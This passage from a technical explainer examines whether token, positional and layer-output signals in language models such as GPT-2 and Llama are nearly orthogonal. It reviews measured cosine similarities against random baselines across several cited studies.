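Any difference in how these two models learned could come from the data, the loss or the optimizer as easily as from the stream. The small task of Nichani and colleagues would allow a cleaner comparison, because an additive stream with 120 coordinates can match the concatenated one exactly. Training models with 120 coordinates and with fewer, using the same data and optimizer, would show how much of any difference comes from interference.

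## Are the signals in real language models nearly orthogonal?

Some signals in real language models are nearly orthogonal, though not simply because they are random. In most large models, two unrelated token embeddings overlap only somewhat more than random vectors of the same width. GPT-2's token embeddings overlap far more, but its positional embeddings lie mostly in a few dimensions that the token embeddings hardly use. Layer outputs overlap systematically with what the residual stream already contains.

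Researchers usually measure overlap by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For random vectors in d dimensions, its magnitude is typically about 1/√d. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a low value doesn't guarantee that a later layer can read a signal. If the other signal is much longer, even a small overlap may obscure it.

### Token embeddings in 45 open models

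*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of token embeddings in each of 45 open models. For each model, it reports a threshold ε, the mean of these similarities plus two standard deviations. This threshold is meant to roughly separate the chance overlaps of unrelated tokens from the larger overlaps of related ones, such as "cat" and "cats".

The models fall into two groups, 31 with ε below 0.1 and 14 with ε above 0.2. For independent random vectors, ε would be 2/√d. The table includes this baseline for some of the models.

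| Model | Width | Measured ε | ε for random vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.282 | 0.044 | 6.4 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 2,880 | 0.281 | 0.037 | 7.5 |
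| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 | 28 |

In the lower group, the ratio ranges from 1.4 to 4.5. These embeddings are nearly orthogonal, but less so than random ones. Extra width also reduces ε less than it would with random vectors. Llama 3.1 405B is four times as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, which should halve ε, but ε falls only from 0.055 to 0.048.

Guha concludes instead that training packs embeddings more tightly than chance allows. Guha calculates that a random draw at the width of Llama 2 7B could keep only about 277 vectors within an ε of 0.0645, while the model has 32,000 tokens. But these numbers aren't comparable, because the limit of 277 applies if every pair must stay below ε, and in the trained model roughly 2% of the pairs, or about 12 million, lie above it.

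The same mismatch affects Guha's estimate that Llama 2 7B has room for 40 million nearly orthogonal directions, since Guha treats ε as a limit on every pair. The estimate also depends heavily on the fitted formula. A simpler formula in the same paper, with one fitted constant instead of four, gives about 2.2 billion. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models.

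Nearly all the models in the upper group have tied embeddings, which means they use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Untied models learn a separate matrix for each purpose. Guha found that in several of these, a token's input and output embeddings were largely orthogonal, as they are in the random model of Bietti and colleagues. Guha suggests that a single matrix can't serve both purposes and keep its vectors apart. Tying doesn't fully explain the two groups, since a few tied models have a low ε and some untied ones have a high ε.

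### Shared directions and clusters

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, and its token embeddings share a strong common direction. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.27 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.054. Random vectors would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.036. Across 13 older models, the mean ranged from 0.02 for RoBERTa-base to 0.53 for DistilBERT. Luisto rescales the distributions before comparing their shape with a Gaussian, so the comparison doesn't test whether the mean or the spread is larger than it would be for random vectors.

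This tendency of vectors to crowd into a narrow cone is called anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including tied embeddings, the way training updates rare tokens, and the syntax of language.

Suppose a stream holds the embeddings of ten GPT-2 tokens, each scaled to length 1. With a mean of 0.27, the average read-out is 2.7 instead of 0 for an absent token, and about 3.4 instead of 1 for a present token. The shared direction raises both, so present tokens can still rank above absent ones, but their average lead shrinks from 1 to 0.73. If the remaining variation behaved like independent noise, the largest of 50,257 absent read-outs would be about 0.8 above average, enough to cancel that lead. With random embeddings, it would be only about 0.5 above average.

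GPT-2 embeddings also vary in length, with a standard deviation of about 11% of the mean. Longer candidates therefore get a larger contribution from the shared component, which distorts the ranking further unless the model subtracts that component first.

A small mean doesn't rule out large overlaps. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which proposes computing token embeddings from spelling, measured mean similarities in six recent models. They ranged from 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3-Base to 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M. GPT-OSS-120B had a mean of only 0.05, but Guha's ε for the same model is 0.23. Together, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.09, five times the random value. (The paper calls this model an extreme case of anisotropy because its average embedding has a length of 22, but that length also depends on the scale of the embeddings.)

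To see which tokens overlap most, the paper also subtracted the average embedding and found the five nearest neighbours of each of 20 probe words, then did the same with random Gaussian vectors. In the trained models, almost half the neighbours differed from the probe only in capitals, spaces or punctuation, while almost none did among the random vectors. For the two word families least affected by how tokenizers split words, the share in the trained models was two thirds. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, the nearest neighbours of "run" were all variants of "run" itself, rather than "runs" or "running".

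The trained embeddings of pairs such as "run" and "RUN" are far from orthogonal. These two have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with a typical 0.014 for random vectors with 5,120 coordinates, the width of Qwen3-32B, one of the six models. Reading out "RUN" from a stream that contains "run" therefore gives a substantial value. This is interference if the model has to distinguish the two, but it can help a head that attends to earlier uses of the same word.

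Clusters also form by meaning. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that token embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the stream. Tokens whose neighbourhoods have especially few dimensions often belong to groups with related meanings. The orientations of token embeddings relative to one another also tend to be similar across language models. Independent random vectors would not agree in this way, so at least some of the overlaps reflect relationships between the tokens. Related tokens tend to occur in the same text, so the errors from their overlaps can add up instead of cancelling.

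### Positions in a subspace of their own

GPT-2 adds a learned positional embedding to each token embedding. In the LessWrong forum post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) found that three dimensions account for about 90% of the variance among the positional embeddings, which form a helix when plotted in those dimensions. The post gives no random baseline, but for 1,024 random vectors of width 768, the best three dimensions would account for only about 1.4% of the variance.

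In the discussion below the post, Yedidia adds that the token embeddings lie mostly outside these three dimensions, so adding the two vectors is almost the same as concatenating them, as one commenter had suggested. This differs from random near-orthogonality because training has placed the positional signal in a small subspace that contains little of the token signal. The two can therefore remain separate even in a narrow stream.

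The price is that positions overlap strongly with each other. A simplified version of the helix, a single circle, shows the consequences. Let position t have the vector

p_t = (cos ωt, sin ωt), with ω = 2π/1,024.

1. Rotating p_t backwards by the angle ω gives p_{t−1}, whatever t is. One 2 × 2 matrix can therefore do the work of the 1,023 outer products that random positions would need.
2. If a head uses this rotation to look for the previous position, its score for position j is cos(ω(t − 1 − j)). The right position scores 1.
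3. The positions on either side of it score 0.99998. To give the right position ten times their attention, the head would have to multiply its scores by about 120,000.

A slow circle lets a head find only an approximate position. To find the exact position, the head needs components that change faster from one position to the next. Low overlap between tokens and positions therefore doesn't show that a head can read the exact position.

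Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, looked for the same separation in every layer. They split the stream vector at position t of sequence c into four parts:

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}.

Here μ is the average over all sequences and positions. The positional part pos_t is the average at position t over all sequences, minus μ. The context part ctx_c is the average over all positions in sequence c, minus μ, and mostly reflects the topic of the text. The remainder includes information about individual tokens.

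The positional parts occupied only about 9 to 13 dimensions in the pretrained models. Song and Zhong measured the cosine similarity between positional and context parts. They compared all models with a random baseline of "about 0.1", but the baseline should depend on the model's width and on whether the figures are averages, as the results caption states, or maxima, as the main text states. The table gives the average and maximum baselines for independent random vectors, using 6,400 sequences of 512 positions.

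| Model | Width | Measured similarity | Average random pair | Largest random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| BERT | 768 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| BLOOM | 1,024 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.19–0.32 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

GPT-2's positional and context parts overlap slightly more than random vectors do if the measurements are averages, but far less if they are maxima. In Llama 2, they overlap more than random vectors do in either case. These figures don't measure the overlap between positions and individual tokens, because token information is mostly in the remainder.

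The attention weights give more direct evidence that GPT-2 uses the separation. Song and Zhong found that in many heads, the attention matrix was roughly the sum of two parts. One acts on about 20 dimensions aligned with the positional subspace. The other is a diagonal matrix, which strengthens or weakens the match between tokens.

They also split attention scores into four terms, one for each pairing of the query's positional or non-positional part with the key's. These terms correspond to blocks in a concatenated model. The position-position term dominated in a head that attends to neighbouring tokens, while the term without positions dominated in heads that attend to an identical token or to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. The position-position and token-token blocks have these same roles in the induction head, although the paper illustrates them with only three heads.

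A theorem in the same paper explains why low overlap would help. If W stores few pairs, the exponential of an attention score is approximately a product of four factors, one for each combination, and each factor can have its own weights. The proof bounds each unwanted term in the exponent by the number of stored pairs times the largest overlap. For ten pairs and an overlap of 0.05, the bound allows an error of 0.5 in the exponent, or a factor of 1.6 in the exponential, so the guarantee is useful only for matrices that store very few pairs.

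Most of this evidence concerns an older design. As *Curved Inference* (2025) notes, models with rotary positional embeddings add no positional vector to the stream, which starts as the token embedding alone. Instead, each head rotates its queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. This resembles the rotation in the circle example, but it happens after the head has read the stream, so the positional code takes up no width there. Llama 2 works this way. (BLOOM also adds no positional vector and adjusts the attention scores directly.)

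Some positional information still enters the stream through the heads' outputs. By Song and Zhong's measure, the positional part of Llama 2's stream had 3% to 4% of the whole stream's magnitude at the input and 6% to 22% after the first layer. In most later layers, nearly all of the positional part lay along a single direction.

### Outputs of different layers

If each layer wrote in fresh random directions, its output would be nearly orthogonal to everything already in the stream. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-2 small works like the vector symbolic systems that Frady and colleagues analysed. They plotted the inner products between the vectors within each of several weight matrices. They saw little besides a bright diagonal, where each vector is paired with itself, and took this as a sign of near-orthogonality.

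They judge these plots by eye and report no comparison with random matrices. A bright diagonal is also weak evidence of near-orthogonality, because it can appear even when the vectors are not nearly orthogonal. They describe GPT-2's word embeddings as nearly orthogonal too, but with Luisto's mean similarity of 0.27, the diagonal would still be nearly four times as bright as the average entry. The plots also compare vectors within one matrix rather than the outputs of different layers.

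A second experiment tested communication between parts of the model. For each neuron in the first MLP, Knittel and colleagues built a plain sum of token embeddings and attention outputs to match the neuron's input weights as closely as possible. For more than 80% of the neurons, the sum had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the weights. In the middle layers, where the sums could also include outputs of earlier MLPs, 30% to 50% of neurons reached a similarity of at least 0.3.

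Choosing from so many candidates can produce high similarities by chance. If a weight vector of width 768 and 50,257 token vectors are all random, the five token vectors that best match the weight vector each have a similarity of about 0.14 with it, and their sum has a similarity of 0.3. The similarity rises to 0.5 for the sum of the best 20 and about 0.6 for the best 40. Knittel and colleagues probably considered fewer candidates for each neuron, since they first listed the most similar neurons for each token. Most of their sums had up to 40 vectors. We can't tell how much of their result is due to chance without a run on random weights.

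Some matches are far more convincing. For one neuron in the second layer, two neurons in the first layer were enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.91, whereas the best two of 50,257 random vectors would reach about 0.2. Another neuron's matches were mostly first names, which random matching would not produce. In one circuit, setting a neuron's output to zero lowered the model's score for "to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening". This shows that the model used the signal, which cosine similarity alone cannot show. Knittel and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

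A cosine similarity near 0 between the input and a later layer does not show whether the original embedding is still present, because the stream vectors can grow much longer. When Song and Zhong fed GPT-2 random tokens, the average stream vector was 10.9 times as long after the first layer as at the input, and 110 times as long at the end. The cosine similarity between the input and every later layer was close to 0. If the final sum still contained the original embedding and everything else were unrelated to it, the similarity would be about 1/110, or 0.009, which is less than the chance level of 0.036. The similarity would also be close to 0 if the layers had removed the embedding completely. Even if the embedding were still present, a plain read-out would fail, because the embedding would contribute 1 and the noise would be about 4.

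The evidence of overlap is clearer in a newer and much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output with the stream it is added to, using ten grade-school maths problems. The average similarity was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It switched abruptly to positive in the middle of the model. They give no random baseline, but random vectors of width 8,192 would typically have a similarity of about 0.011 in size, with either sign equally likely, so long runs of one sign suggest that the overlap is learned.

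Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative value as erasing something from the stream and a positive value as strengthening it. Erasing would help an additive stream of fixed width, because removing a signal makes room for another.

They also point out that the measure can miss changes, especially if signals are in superposition. Suppose a stream holds 26 orthogonal unit signals, and a layer completely removes one and writes a new one. The similarity between the layer's output and the stream is then only −1/√52, or about −0.14. If the layer instead removes one signal and doubles another, the similarity is exactly 0.

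The outputs of a single layer may also be confined to few directions. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) found that layer updates are concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace. It studied several Pythia models, a small GPT-2 variant and two Mamba models, which are not transformers. Two updates from the same layer can therefore interfere more than the full width suggests, as in a narrow head. The measurement does not show whether different layers use the same subspace.

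Csordás and colleagues removed layers' outputs to find out which ones later layers use. Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the computations of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers, but it affected the model's prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. When they removed one layer's output from the input of just one later layer, the effect was strong for only a few pairs of layers. Most of what the second half writes therefore has to be readable mainly by the output matrix, not by every layer in between.
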